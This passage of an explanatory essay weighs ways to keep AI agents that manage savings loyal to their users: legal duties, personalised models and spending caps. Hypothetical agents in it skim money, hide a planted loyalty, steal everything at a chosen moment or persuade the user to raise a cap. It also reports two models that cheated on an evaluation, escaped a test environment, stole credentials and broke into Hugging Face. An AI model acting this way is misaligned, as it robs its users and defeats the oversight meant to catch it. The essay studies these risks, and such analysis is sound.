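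*Designing Loyalty*, which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published in August 2026, places the duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require these companies to disclose commissions and similar ties, and forbid them from steering users towards their own products or partners when that materially harms the user. Companies could use the data an agent gathers only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to other uses. In sensitive areas such as finance, they would need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions. The brief calls for a statute because existing agency law requires a degree of direct control that users do not have over these companies.

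The brief gives two reasons for not leaving enforcement to users. First, disclosure helps only people who have time to read it and another service to switch to. The earlier fund experiment also suggests that disclosure offers limited protection, since knowing about a chatbot's conflict of interest did not reduce its influence. Second, private lawsuits fail because the user can't see the breach and the individual loss is small. The skimming agent would cost its user about 1,350 in the first year, and few people would sue over that amount. The brief therefore also recommends that companies report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

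In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks would attach duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to some relationships between users and AI. He distinguishes systems that companies market for traditional fiduciary roles from those onto which users project such a role. A company selling a "personal investment adviser" would be an obvious candidate for these duties. Written contracts, like the one in Greenwood's tests, could add more specific promises.

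These rules would work best against a conflict of interest or a planted loyalty, because somebody profits from it and a court can take the profit away. No company profits from an aim that arose by accident in training, so the law can do little more than encourage care beforehand and compensate the user afterwards. Compensation would still help a saver who lost everything in month 80, unless so many agents turned at once that the claims were too large to pay in full. If a million copies each took 150,000, the claims would total 150 billion.

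### An agent modelled on its user

The measures so far assume that the agent's goals may differ from its user's. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern Branwen, 2026) proposes reducing this difference by training a separate model for each person to reproduce that person's values, preferences and personality.

The agent would learn from the user's messages, notes and past decisions, and keep updating its weights as it worked. When unsure, it would ask, then train on the answer so it doesn't have to ask again. Branwen says this "weakly solves the principal-agent problem" by making the two parties as alike as possible. If this worked, *S* would hardly tempt the agent, because its own values would favor leaving the money where it is. He also expects such a model to be harder to hijack, because a model that knows whose savings these are has no reason to obey instructions in a stranger's email. He describes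 this as speculation.

Branwen says the idea does not solve the wider problem of aligning AI, and he thinks such an agent probably could not oversee millions of superintelligent systems. In summer 2026 he was exploring a first prototype, based on about a gigabyte of his own writing. He tells designers to plan to spend more than $1,000 a month, which is all the savings agent earns in its first month.

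A model could also learn to predict what its user would say without sharing the user's aims. If someone had planted a loyalty in the underlying model, personal training might not remove it. Knowing the user well would then make the model better at manipulating them.

Even an agent proven completely loyal to its user might be unwelcome to everyone else. Branwen wants the agent free of its maker's rules about what its user may think or say. Cheong and colleagues warn that undivided loyalty to one user could be dangerous if the agent ignored safety rules to serve someone with harmful plans.

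### What the limits cost

A spending cap that stops a thief from sending 200,000 to a stranger also stops a loyal agent from paying for the user's house. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that wider access to data makes an agent more useful, and that requiring approval for every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Branwen, who wants to become a hundred times more productive, points out that if a job needs its user's attention for a tenth of the time it now takes, no agent can make it more than ten times faster.

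If the gains that the broker moves out of the agent's reach earn 0.4% a month in an ordinary fund, the 150,000 cap costs the user about 40,000 over ten years, leaving about 290,000 instead of 330,000. Without the cap, a waiting agent might try to take everything in month 80, with an even chance of success. For a user who thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is disloyal, that risk costs about 8,000 on average by the end of the ten years, a fifth of what the cap costs. On averages alone, the cap is worth having only if the user puts the chance of disloyalty above about 25%.

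Few people should make decisions about their life savings based on the average outcome alone, since losing everything is much worse than losing an eighth. A small business that can absorb a loss might reasonably rely on the average. The comparison is harder when the benefit is a scientific discovery or a medical treatment, because nobody knows beforehand what a less restricted agent would have found.

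A user can also accept the drawbacks of a cap without getting its protection. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models, trying to cheat on their evaluation, had escaped a closed test environment, stolen credentials and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An agent that can break into a technology company's systems may also be able to reach a saver's second account.

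A disloyal agent may be able to get the cap raised without breaking in anywhere. After five good years, it can truthfully tell the user that the cap is costing them money and ask them to raise it. A loyal agent might well give the same advice.
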